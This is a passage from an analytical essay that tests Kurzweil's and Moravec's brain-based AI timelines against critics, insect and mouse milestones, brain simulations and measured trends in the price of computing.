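A decade later, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged the idea that brain science could keep to this schedule. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they argued that major discoveries come irregularly and that the work becomes harder as it advances. As researchers study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, an effect Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake".

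Kurzweil's favourite counterexample was the human genome. In 2001 he recalled that biochemists in the mid-1980s had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of it and expected the rest to take centuries. But if the amount sequenced each year doubles, the whole job takes a little over thirteen years. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* points out that this might not apply to the brain, because the last tenth of the genome was about as hard to sequence as the first. On some other problems, each 1% of improvement might be ten times harder than the one before. Tools that double in power every year take 3.3 years to become ten times better, so progress on such a problem would stay at 1% every 3.3 years and never accelerate. These figures are only illustrative, and nobody has measured how quickly the difficulty of understanding the brain increases.

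AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* makes a similar criticism of Allen and Greaves' article. Allen and Greaves consider getting the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch, and they expect none of these approaches to succeed by 2045. AI Impacts replies that their case depends on progress being too slow, and that the article gives little evidence for this. To judge whether progress is too slow, we would need comparable measures of how far brain science and AI have come and how fast they are moving.

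On the separate question of duplicating a brain, Cannon (2011) objected in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves answer that even a good scan has to be combined with knowledge of how the scanned parts behave. The evidence in Carlsmith favours them. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of a roundworm's 302 neurons since 1986, but as of 2020 no simulation behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

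Better data may not bring understanding either. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Jonas and Kording (2017), who applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, the 6502. They could observe and alter every part of it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The methods found interesting patterns but gave no meaningful description of how the chip processed information. This result casts doubt on Kurzweil's argument that the exponential improvement of brain scanning is a reason to expect usable designs.

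In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only a 2001 essay and ignored the arguments of his 2005 book. He had written the book partly to answer critics who said software was making no progress or that the brain was too complicated.

### Does the genome limit the brain's complexity?

One of Kurzweil's arguments that the brain is not too complicated is based on the size of the genome. In 2001 he put the useful information in the genome at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word, he noted. He used different figures in a 2010 talk. He started with the genome's three billion base pairs, each worth two bits, which he rounded to about 800 million bytes. He said that compression reduces this to about 50 million bytes and that about half of those concern the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code. The neuroscientist Terrence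 Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain.

The biologist PZ Myers responded to a press report of the talk in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He called the argument's premise "utterly false" because the genome does not contain the brain's design. It contains instructions for making proteins, along with rules that control when cells make them. The brain takes shape during development, as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. Deriving a brain from the genome would require simulating that whole process.

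Myers used a protein called RHEB as an example. It has 184 amino acids, so Kurzweil's arithmetic would compress it into about 12 bytes. But RHEB interacts with several other proteins to help control how cells grow and multiply. Biologists learned this from experiments because they couldn't calculate it from the sequence. Myers expected the same to be true of all the proteins in the brain.

Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. He had also said two decades, not one. Skepticblog quotes his narrower claim that the genome limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with its environment. He added that the brain is repetitive, with a module of four types of neurons repeated about ten billion times in the cerebellum and a more complicated module repeated about a billion times in the cortex. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t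 understand the brain*, replied that his objection had never been about the timescale, and that Kurzweil had given no reason for any date beyond vague talk of exponential growth.

Skepticblog agrees more with Myers. A brain interacts with its environment throughout its development, so the genome does not describe a finished brain in advance. The visual cortex, for instance, needs visual stimulation to organise itself. The modules are also not simple copies, because each has its own connections to other regions and to the body. The regions that researchers have modelled best, such as the primary visual cortex, are also the most regular, so they may be a poor guide to the regions that handle language or planning.

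Part of Kurzweil's argument still holds. He estimated that describing the brain's connections would take a million times more information than the genome contains. If that is even roughly right, genes cannot specify each connection, so most of the detail has to come from general rules of growth, from chance and from experience. An engineer trying to build a machine that learns as well as a brain might not have to design every connection either.

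But the length of a program is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. Twenty-five million bytes are 200 million bits, and there are 2^200,000,000 different ways to fill them. We can know that one of these would work without knowing when we will find it. Myers is also right that the genome does nothing without cells to read it, and a programmer who started from the genome would have to supply the equivalent of the cells' chemistry. Someone who only wants the brain's abilities may be able to use something much simpler.

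### Moravec's evidence from the history of AI

Moravec's argument that AI's performance follows its hardware doesn't depend on any of this. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) describes what followed the decades at 1 MIPS. Personal computers reached 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997, and in those years machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

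The timing fits his claim, but researchers were also finding better methods, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from hardware. The timing is also evidence only that more computing power leads to better AI. To predict a date, forecasters need to know how much computing power is enough for human ability, and they cannot work that out from the speed of a 1997 computer.

Moravec used chess to check the estimated amount of computing power. Chess programs had avoided the shortage of computing power because the game's prestige attracted large companies and designers of special machines. The best programs' ratings rose from a very weak 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. Moravec credits a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring of positions and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine.

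By his estimate, Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3 million MIPS computer. He put the human brain at 100 million MIPS, so the machine that beat Kasparov had about one thirtieth of a brain's computing power:

3,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 ≈ 1/30

Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov, though hardly anyone else, could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. He concluded that the result supported his estimate of the whole brain's computing power.

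This check is weak because nobody has measured Kasparov's efficiency. If Deep Blue had won with 300,000 MIPS, an efficiency of 1/300 would have sounded just as reasonable. Its actual win is compatible with almost any estimate of the brain's computing power above 3 million MIPS, so it gives little reason to prefer 100 million.

A different task would also have given a very different ratio. Moravec says that people's ability to do general-purpose calculation is below a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. A computer can therefore equal a person at arithmetic with less than one part in 10^14 of the power he assigns to the brain. Nobody concludes from this that the brain's true figure is one instruction per second, because arithmetic suits computers much better than brains. Chess may also suit computers better, though to a lesser degree.

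The two players chose their moves in different ways. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, while Searle thought a good human player might calculate a few hundred at most. Deep Blue's special chips were also useless for anything but chess, and its general-purpose part provided only 1,000 MIPS. Moravec notes that a general-purpose machine may need ten times the resources of one built for a single task.

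Chess supports the more modest claim that extra computing power can improve a machine's ability when programmers already have a workable method. The game has fixed rules and an obvious winner, and machines got steadily better at it with more computing power until they beat every human player. Whether other abilities would improve in the same way depends on having a method that can use the extra power.

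### What deep learning changed

Deep learning supplied such a method for many tasks. Programmers set up a large artificial neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure gradually changes those numbers until the network does its task well. Carlsmith describes training as a way of turning computation, data and other resources into software that we wouldn't otherwise know how to make.

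This weakens Allen and Greaves's argument considerably. They thought that nobody could create the software for human-level AI without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. But researchers can train a network to do a complex task without understanding how the network does it. Carlsmith quotes the neuroscientists Lillicrap and Kording (2019), who point out that we can have a complete description of a trained network and still not understand how it processes information. Cannon was therefore right that understanding is not always necessary, though the method that worked was training rather than scanning.

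Moravec's view looks better for the same reason. If computation helps to produce software as well as run it, cheaper hardware also makes software easier to develop. Carlsmith calls the availability of FLOP/s a key cause of recent AI progress. Kurzweil also deserves some credit for naming neural networks and other "self-organizing" methods in 2001 as a way to build complex systems without brittle, hand-written rules, although he still expected the crucial designs to come from the brain.

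However, training is also a problem for any forecast that compares a brain's computing speed with a computer's, because training a system can take vastly more computation than running it. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a network that classifies photographs. It needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many.

To see what this means in practice, imagine a computer just fast enough to run ResNet-152 at ten images per second. It performs 10^11 FLOP/s. Training the network on the same computer would take

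10^19 ÷ 10^11 = 10^8 seconds

or a little over three years. By the standard of Kurzweil's chart, this computer has all the power that the task requires. Its owner would still have nothing to run on it for three years, unless someone else had already trained the network on a bigger machine.

A $1,000 computer usually would not have to train the system it runs, because developers can train a system once and then copy it. This makes the price in Kurzweil's milestone rather arbitrary. The first human-level system could appear long before $1,000 buys as much computing power as a brain has, if a company or government can afford to train and run it on expensive hardware. It could also appear long afterwards, if training costs far more than anyone can pay.

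Hardware fast enough to match Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing power already existed in 2020, but it didn't come with software that could do everything people can do. Ten V100 graphics chips, which cost about $100,000 in total, matched his best guess. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, reached 4 × 10^17 operations per second, above the top of his main range.

Some forecasters have since replaced the brain's computing speed with an estimate of the computation needed for training. This estimate at least begins to quantify the software problem, but it doesn't settle what abilities a given kind of training will produce, which Carlsmith calls a centrally important question.

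### Memory, bandwidth, data and a body

Operations per second are only one of the things a computer needs. The table compares a V100 with the brain, using figures from Carlsmith. The figure for the brain's bandwidth, the rate at which it moves information, is Christiano's rough, unchecked estimate. The memory figure is based on the assumption that each synapse stores about one byte.

| Resource | One V100 | Human brain | V100s needed to match the brain |
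|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10 |
| Memory, bytes | 3 × 10^10 | 10^14 to 10^15 | about 3,000 to 30,000 |
| Short-distance bandwidth, bytes per second | 10^12 | 10^11 | less than 1 |
| Long-distance bandwidth, bytes per second | 3 × 10^11 | 10^9 | less than 1 |

Ten chips are enough to match the brain in operations per second, but matching its memory takes thousands. At $10,000 each, the larger cluster would cost between $30 million and $300 million, and it would perform at least 300 times as many operations per second as Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. Slower storage is much cheaper, but the processors then spend more time waiting for data. The brain largely avoids this problem because it stores long-term memories in the same place that it computes. So even if we agreed on a figure for the brain, the date when a given sum buys matching hardware would depend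 on which resource we count.

Training also requires suitable data, and computing power can't always replace it. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go from about five million games against itself. It could produce its own examples because the rules of Go determine who has won. No such rule determines whether a machine has given good legal advice or comforted a friend, so developers have to get examples or judgements elsewhere, usually from people.

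Many human tasks also require a body. Carlsmith's estimates cover only the brain's part in such tasks, so a computer that matched the brain's computing power would still need hands to cook dinner. The body matters for learning too. Skepticblog notes that the brain's motor system develops by moving the body against gravity. A computer without a body would have to learn about movement from simulations or from recordings of people and robots, and the brain estimates don't show how much computation that would take.

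## Checking the insect and mouse milestones against behaviour

The insect and the mouse come before the human on Kurzweil's chart, and their dates have passed. If $1,000 bought an insect's brainpower in 2001 and machines still can't do what insects do, we have reason to doubt the human date too. Piekniewski made this argument in 2024, using a bee as his test case.

### A bee for $1,000

Piekniewski asks what a machine with an insect's brain should be able to do once a person gives it an order. Many times a day, a bee flies for miles through unfamiliar country, recognises a particular kind of flower, collects nectar and finds its way back to the hive without satellite navigation. The military equivalent would be a drone that carries a grenade for miles into enemy territory, picks a target, drops the grenade and flies home. In 2024, people in Ukraine were still flying drones by remote control.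 He concludes that Kurzweil was wrong by at least 23 years and that we shouldn't expect human-like intelligence before the late 2040s.

The figure of 23 years depends on which insect we choose. The computer scientist Lemire (2017), who made an earlier version of the bee argument on his blog, gives the honeybee just under a million neurons and about a billion synapses. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot*. Kurzweil's rule of 200 calculations per second for each connection gives

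fly: 5 × 10^7 × 200 = 10^10 calculations per second

bee: 10^9 × 200 = 2 × 10^11 calculations per second

His price formula reaches the fly's figure in 2002 and the bee's in 2007. The 2001 milestone therefore fits a fly, and a bee was due about six years later. Measured from the bee's date, the delay as of 2024 is 17 years instead of 23.

Piekniewski also counts from the year of the hardware, but Kurzweil's 1999 book predicted human abilities about ten years after the matching hardware. Kurzweil gave no such gap for insects. If the same gap applied, an artificial bee would have been due in about 2017, only seven years before Piekniewski wrote.

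### Drones and small robots in 2025 and 2026

Drones now depend less on their pilots. Automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* gives figures that CSIS gathered from soldiers and manufacturers. When software steers the last stretch of the flight, the share of small attack drones that hit their targets rises from 10–20% to 70–80%. The software recognises targets from an average of one kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres. One company sells a navigation module for $50 to $100, so this part of the job costs far less than Kurzweil's $1,000.

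Some drones can also cover long distances without relying on satellites. Russia's Geran attack drones can navigate using stored images of the terrain (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). But these are one-way weapons, and Piekniewski admires the bee partly for its ability to make the return trip.

Sources disagree on whether any drone does the whole job alone. McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that, as of September 2026, fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield. The Decoder reports CSIS's finding that no system in Ukraine finds, selects and attacks targets independently. However, The AI Policy Podcast discusses a report by military AI researcher Kateryna Bondar, which claims that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat. One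 such system would weaken Piekniewski's evidence, though it would still have to return home to pass his test.

Remote control is an imperfect measure of what machines can do, because armies have other reasons to keep a person involved. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) reports that human oversight remained critical in decisions to attack. A drone's mistake can also do more harm than the loss of a bee does to its hive. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could go wrong on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

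The closest match to the bee's return flight is a small drone from a laboratory in Delft, described in *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026). The drone copies two of the bee's methods. The first is path integration, which means keeping a running total of the directions and distances travelled to work out the way home. Small errors build up in that total, so the drone also copies the bee's learning flight. Before a long trip, it flies briefly near home, taking pictures in all directions, and a small neural network learns to estimate the direction and distance to the starting point from each picture. On the way back, the drone uses path integration until it should be close to home, then switches to the network to correct the error.

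It came within half a metre of home on every flight of 30 to 110 metres, and on 70% of flights of 200 to 600 metres. At the largest outdoor site, it succeeded on 80% of flights on calm days and 50% in strong wind. These percentages come from only four or five full flights in each setting. The researchers placed objects on the ground at that site as landmarks. They trained most of the networks on a laptop. The longest trip covered up to 600 metres on the way out, but the straight path home was only 150 metres, whereas bees can range several kilometres from the hive.

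Hsiao and colleagues at MIT developed a flapping-wing robot nearly the size of an insect. It weighs 1.29 grams, including 244 milligrams of sensors and electronics. Earlier robots of this size needed outside cameras and computers to stay in the air, which kept most of them within a space about half a metre across. In a 30-second flight without the outside cameras, the new robot avoided obstacles and landed on a sunflower. Zewe (2026) notes in *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers* that a person chose the route as the robot flew and that it still drew its power from outside. The same laboratory had already matched insects in speed and acceleration, according to MIT News' *MIT engineers design an aerial microrobot* (2025), but a robot can fly as fast as a bumblebee without being able to navigate back to a hive.

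| Part of the bee's task | Closest machine | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Flying for miles without satellites | Russian long-range drones | A return flight |
| Finding the way home | Delft drone | A bee's range, and reliability in wind |
| Recognising a target | Ukrainian targeting software | Independence from an operator |
| Landing on a flower | MIT robot | Its own choice of route, and its own power |

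None of these machines does the whole sequence, let alone many times a day. Piekniewski's claim that artificial insects are late therefore still holds in 2026, but it is weaker now that machines do several parts of the task.

### Can we add the same delay to the human date?

Piekniewski reaches the late 2040s by assuming that the human milestone will be delayed by at least as many years as the insect one. He doesn't say which human date he adds the delay to. Adding 23 years to 2019, the date in Kurzweil's 1999 book, gives 2042. Starting from 2023, the hardware date in the 2005 book, gives 2046, and starting from 2029, Kurzweil's date for human ability, gives 2052.

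A bigger problem is that the reason for the delay matters. Suppose insects are late because their brains do far more computing than Kurzweil thought. On his own curve, computing power per dollar rises about five million times between 2001 and 2024. If an insect brain needed everything that $1,000 buys on the curve in 2024, it would need about 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, or twice what Kurzweil gives a human. If his human figure were too low by the same factor, the human brain would need

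10^16 × 5 × 10^6 = 5 × 10^22 calculations per second

This is about fifty times the limit that the brain's energy supply sets for ordinary 8-bit operations. An error that makes every brain estimate too low by the same factor can't plausibly explain a delay this long.

More likely, nobody had the right software, sensors or bodies for an artificial insect. If so, we have no reason to expect the same delay for human abilities, which might need different methods and attract much more money. Under the rule, if there is still no complete artificial bee in 2026, the delay also grows to 25 years and the forecast date for human abilities moves two years later, even if AI has improved greatly in the meantime.

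Piekniewski doubts that brains belong on the chart. That doubt is hard to reconcile with his forecast date, because adding a fixed delay makes sense only if the chart puts the animals in the right order and the right distance apart.

### What simulated brains can do

Brain simulations are another way to check the lower labels. If a computer runs a model with as many neurons as an animal has, we can see whether the model behaves like the animal.

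The easiest case should be *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. It has about 7,000 connections, which Kurzweil's rule converts to 1.4 million calculations per second. His formula reaches that level in about 1986, the year the worm's wiring diagram was published. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm simulation project, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the worm's behaviour. A Chinese team has since published BAAIWorm (2024), which connects simulated neurons to a simulated body and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement towards something that attracts it. This is progress, but that movement is a small part of what a worm does.

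Besides the wiring diagram, researchers need to know how strong each connection is, whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, and how chemical signals change it from moment to moment.

Fruit-fly models have been more successful at reproducing a few specific reactions. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the wiring diagram of the adult fly's brain into a model of more than 125,000 neurons that runs on a laptop. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. They tested such predictions in living flies, and most were correct. They had similar success with the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. But the model has no body and doesn't learn, so it can't search for food.

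Researchers can also copy a single circuit and leave out the rest of the brain. In *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation*, Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2024) put the bee's path-integration circuit on BrainScaleS-2, a chip whose electronic circuits imitate neurons and run 1,000 times faster than biology. The circuit guided virtual bees back to their starting point after they had explored at random, a behaviour that much larger simulations have never attempted. The researchers improved the circuit by trial and selection over 320 generations and 4,800 journeys, which took about half an hour.

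In 2009, IBM researchers announced the best-known large brain simulation, a model with 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses, which they said exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex. It ran hundreds of times slower than real time on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. Henry Markram, who led a rival project to simulate brain tissue in detail, called the claim a hoax in an open letter. He objected that IBM had reduced each neuron to a single point and left out most of what real neurons do. IBM's claim was correct if scale means the number of neurons and synapses, but the model had none of a cat's abilities, such as seeing, walking or hunting.

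A newer simulation addresses part of Markram's objection. In 2025 researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle and their Japanese colleagues used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They modelled the branches of each neuron and the electrical activity within them. One second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute. This model had no body to control either.

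| Simulation | Neurons | Machine and speed | Behaviour reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, BAAIWorm | up to 302 in the animal | limited by biological data more than by speed | zigzag movement towards an attractant |
| Fruit fly, Shiu and colleagues | over 125,000 | a laptop | feeding and grooming signals, without a body |
| Bee circuit, Schreiber and colleagues | one circuit | one chip, 1,000 times faster than biology | virtual bees return home |
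| Mouse cortex, Allen Institute | about 9 million | Fugaku, about 32 times slower than real time | none |
| Cat-scale cortex, IBM | 1.6 billion | 147,456 processors, hundreds of times slower | none |

The computing power these projects need depends more on the model than on the animal. IBM's machine had a peak speed of about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so running its cat-sized network in real time would have taken more than 10^17. The same calculation for the mouse cortex, using Fugaku's 4 × 10^17 operations per second, gives roughly 10^19. The mouse model needs far more computing power than the cat-sized one, although it has less than a hundredth as many neurons. Both figures are above the 10^16 that Kurzweil assumes for a human when he forecasts dates.

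A program might do what a mouse's brain does without simulating every cell, so these results don't refute the mouse label. But running a "mouse-scale" model on a computer doesn't show that machines have reached the mouse milestone.

### Animals do not form a ladder

Brain size, number of neurons and general cleverness all increase from insect to mouse to human, which makes the order look natural, but they don't increase together across all animals. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist who developed a method for counting brain cells, and her colleagues found about 257 billion neurons in one elephant's brain, roughly three times the human number. Almost all of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. If Kurzweil placed animals by neuron count, the elephant milestone would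 come about a year and a half after the human one, at one doubling a year.

Crows and parrots have brains the size of a nut, yet they solve problems that many mammals with larger brains cannot. Their neurons are small and tightly packed, so a parrot can have as many in its forebrain as a monkey with a much bigger brain. Moravec scaled up from the retina by volume, and a label based on volume would place these birds far too low.

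Animals also can't be ranked on a single scale of ability. If they could, a higher-ranked animal would be able to do everything a lower-ranked one can. But bees tell other bees where to find flowers, as Lemire points out, and a mouse can't do that. A person dropped several kilometres from home in unfamiliar country, without a map, might be worse than a bee at finding the way back. Each species evolved the skills its way of life requires, and many of these are not simpler versions of human skills.

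Machines have acquired abilities in an even stranger order. Moravec observed in his book *Mind Children* (1988) that it is fairly easy to make computers play draughts or take intelligence tests as well as adults, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. He explained this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and seeing feels easy because large parts of the brain do the work without our noticing. Abstract reasoning is so recent that people are not very good at it, so it feels difficult.

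Moravec's paradox is partly compatible with his view that AI progress depends on hardware. If seeing takes much more computation than arithmetic, machines should master arithmetic first and see well only when computers become powerful enough. But this doesn't explain the insect milestone. Moravec estimated that an insect needed only 1 MIPS and that Deep Blue had the equivalent of 3 million, so machines should have matched a bee long before they beat Kasparov. Instead, AI reached expert level at mathematics while robots were still unreliable at moving through the physical world.

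The availability of data may explain some of this, since people have written down a great deal of mathematics but have no comparable record of how to fly through a hedge.

A chart that puts insect, mouse and human on one line can at most order their brains by estimated computing power. It doesn't show the order in which machines will acquire the animals' abilities. Machines reached some human abilities without first matching the bee's, so Kurzweil can't count the insect milestone as a step towards the human one. Nor can Piekniewski infer that human abilities must be at least two decades away because machines can't yet match a bee.

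### Perhaps nobody tried to build a bee

A defender of the chart can answer that the computing power arrived on time, but few people had a reason to use it to build an artificial insect. A company earns more from a program that translates documents than from one that finds flowers. James Marshall, who has studied bee brains, told Fortune (2022) that AI would have advanced faster if researchers had paid more attention to animals with simpler brains.

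The Delft drone supports this reply. Its larger network takes up 42 kilobytes, and a $1,000 computer in 2001 had thousands of times as much memory. Ou and colleagues think the networks might even run on a microcontroller, the kind of small chip found in household appliances. The MIT robot already uses a 7-milligram microcontroller and needs only one of the chip's two cores to work out its position and control its wings. Lifting the equipment was harder than doing the calculations. The robot's electronics use 120 milliwatts, while its artificial muscles use about 2 watts.

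However, some roboticists did work on the problem early on. In 2000, they described Sahabot 2, a wheeled robot that navigated in the desert with methods borrowed from ants. They tested path integration and visual homing in separate experiments, and Ou and colleagues say that later studies did not explore combining them. Probably too few people worked on the problem, and the useful combination took another quarter of a century. The war in Ukraine has since given armies and companies a strong reason to build machines that navigate and find targets without a pilot. If lack of interest was the main obstacle, progress should now be fast.

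Engineers today could test the milestone directly by building a robot insect with modern sensors and a modern airframe, but with a computer no more powerful than $1,000 could buy in 2001, or in 2007 for a bee. They could train the software on any machine, but it would have to run on that computer. If the robot foraged like a bee over several kilometres, in new places and in wind, the original hardware was sufficient and the delay came from software and engineering. If a well-funded team repeatedly failed, then succeeded with the same methods on a computer 1,000 times faster, Kurzweil's figure for the insect was too low.

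Success with far less computing power would also count against the chart. The Delft networks are some evidence of this for the task of getting home. If all of a bee's abilities could run on a microcontroller, the computing power marked by the insect label would be sufficient for those abilities but have little to do with when they became possible. To test whether the label marks a real threshold, engineers would have to run the same kind of software at several computing speeds and see where performance improves.

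The reply that nobody has tried hard enough can excuse any missed milestone unless its defenders say beforehand how much effort would be enough. For the mouse milestone, they would first have to agree on a list of abilities, such as exploring an unfamiliar building, remembering where the food is and escaping from a cat. They would then have to state what budget and how many years should be enough to produce a machine with those abilities.

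## Turning a computing-power match into a date

To get from a brain estimate to a date, forecasters compare the computing power that the milestone requires with what the stated sum buys now, and count the doublings needed to close the gap:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(required power ÷ power available now for the stated sum)

The term log₂ stands for the number of doublings. A gap of 8 takes three doublings, and a gap of 1,000 takes about ten.

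### Two brain figures, one starting point

Moravec and Kurzweil started from different machines, so their published dates are hard to compare. An Apple iBook laptop from 1999 can serve as a common start. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, gives its price as $1,600 and its speed as more than 500 MIPS, so $1,000 bought about 310 MIPS, or 3.1 × 10^8 instructions per second. If we treat an instruction and a calculation as the same thing, the gaps are

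Moravec: 10^14 ÷ (3.1 × 10^8) ≈ 320,000, or 18.3 doublings

Kurzweil: 2 × 10^16 ÷ (3.1 × 10^8) ≈ 64 million, or 25.9 doublings

| Doubling time | Moravec's brain for $1,000 | Kurzweil's brain for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2017 | 2025 |
| 18 months | 2026 | 2038 |
| 2 years | 2036 | 2051 |

With yearly doubling, the formula gives 2025, the same date Kurzweil gave in 1999 for an ordinary personal computer. Moravec's "2020s" fits a doubling time of 14 to 20 months.

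Assuming that computing power doubles every two years instead of every year delays Kurzweil's date by 26 years. Replacing his estimate of the brain's computing power with Moravec's, which is 200 times lower, brings the date forward by 8 to 15 years. The date therefore depends more on the assumed doubling time than on the choice between these two brain estimates.

### How much does a wrong brain figure matter?

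Defenders of these forecasts often argue that exponential growth soon makes up for a bad estimate. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, wrote that raising his upper estimate tenfold would "merely add three to five years". The arithmetic is right for the doubling times he used, one year and 18 months.

Bostrom's dates show how a larger disagreement about the brain's computing power affects a forecast. He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and estimated when its successors would match the brain. He got a date between 2004 and 2008 using Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second for the brain, and 2015 or 2024 using his own upper estimate of 10^17. The thousandfold difference moved the date by 11 to 16 years. His later dates held up well, because the Fugaku supercomputer had passed 10^17 by 2020.

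The table applies the same arithmetic to the ranges that researchers have published. The widest comes from AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

| Disagreement about the brain | Doublings | Years, at 1 year each | At 18 months | At 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5 | 8.3 |
| Moravec's 10^14 or Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 11 | 19 |
| Carlsmith's range, 10^13 to 10^17 | 13.3 | 13 | 20 | 33 |
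| All published figures, 10^12 to 10^28 | 53 | 53 | 80 | 133 |

The defence works for roughly tenfold errors if doublings take 18 months or less. It works best on Kurzweil's 2005 curve, where growth keeps speeding up and a tenfold error around 2023 shifts the date by only three years. It fails for the full published range at any proposed doubling time. Even Carlsmith's narrower range gives dates spanning a generation if doublings take 30 months.

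The defence also assumes that the trend will last through the extra years. Bostrom doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or until about 2012. After that, he thought, forecasters would have to study what was physically possible and accept more uncertainty about the date.

Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, shows how much can depend on this assumption. She took three estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain, 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s, and calculated that computing at those rates would cost about $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour at 2015 prices. If prices fell tenfold every four years, the machines would compete with a worker paid $100 an hour in 12, 28 and 40 years. If each tenfold fall took ten years, this would take 30, 70 and 100 years.

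### How fast computing really got cheaper

It is not extreme to assume that computing costs take ten years to fall tenfold. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) estimated that costs fell tenfold about every four years over the previous 25 years. For the cheapest hardware between about 2011 and 2017, however, it found that a tenfold fall took 10 to 16 years.

| Measurement | Doubling time |
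|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2005 formula, 2005 to 2023 | 1 year |
| Kurzweil's 2024 book, since 2005 | 1.3 to 1.4 years |
| AI Impacts, the 25 years to 2015 | 1.2 years |
| AI Impacts, about 2011 to 2017 | 3 to 5 years |
| Epoch AI, graphics chips | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, graphics chips used for machine learning | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips bought from 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years |

Some of this variation is noise. AI Impacts' *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* points out that a chart covering ten or fifteen orders of magnitude can look convincing even when each point is accurate only to within three orders of magnitude. Errors that large could hide half an order of magnitude of real progress over a few years. When such a chart is used to date a milestone, an error of three orders of magnitude shifts the date by ten years even if computing power doubles every year.

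The sources also measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, based its two earlier doubling times on comparisons of the graphics chips in its dataset. For the latest one, it divided the total performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. This performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. The data cover only three years, which is a short period for fitting a trend, but a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times more cost-effective than its P100 of 2016, which also implies a doubling every 1.7 years.

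In his 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation, and presents this as evidence that the world is on schedule for the singularity. But his 2005 formula implies an increase of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, which is about 20 times the increase he reports.

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* defends the faster curve. It fits a formula like Kurzweil's to the long-run data and gets a present doubling time of 0.93 years. It argues that recent measurements show slower growth because they cover only graphics chips. Each technology speeds up and then levels off, so the long-run curve depends on the next one taking over. Another technology might take over in this way. However, Kurzweil's figure covers 18 years or more and still falls well short of his formula.

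Kurzweil's later dates depend heavily on growth in computing power accelerating. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his 2005 book predicts that $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10^26 by the mid-2040s. That is 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months. At one doubling every 1.7 years, the same 30 doublings would take 51 years.

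### What $1,000 bought in 2020 and 2025

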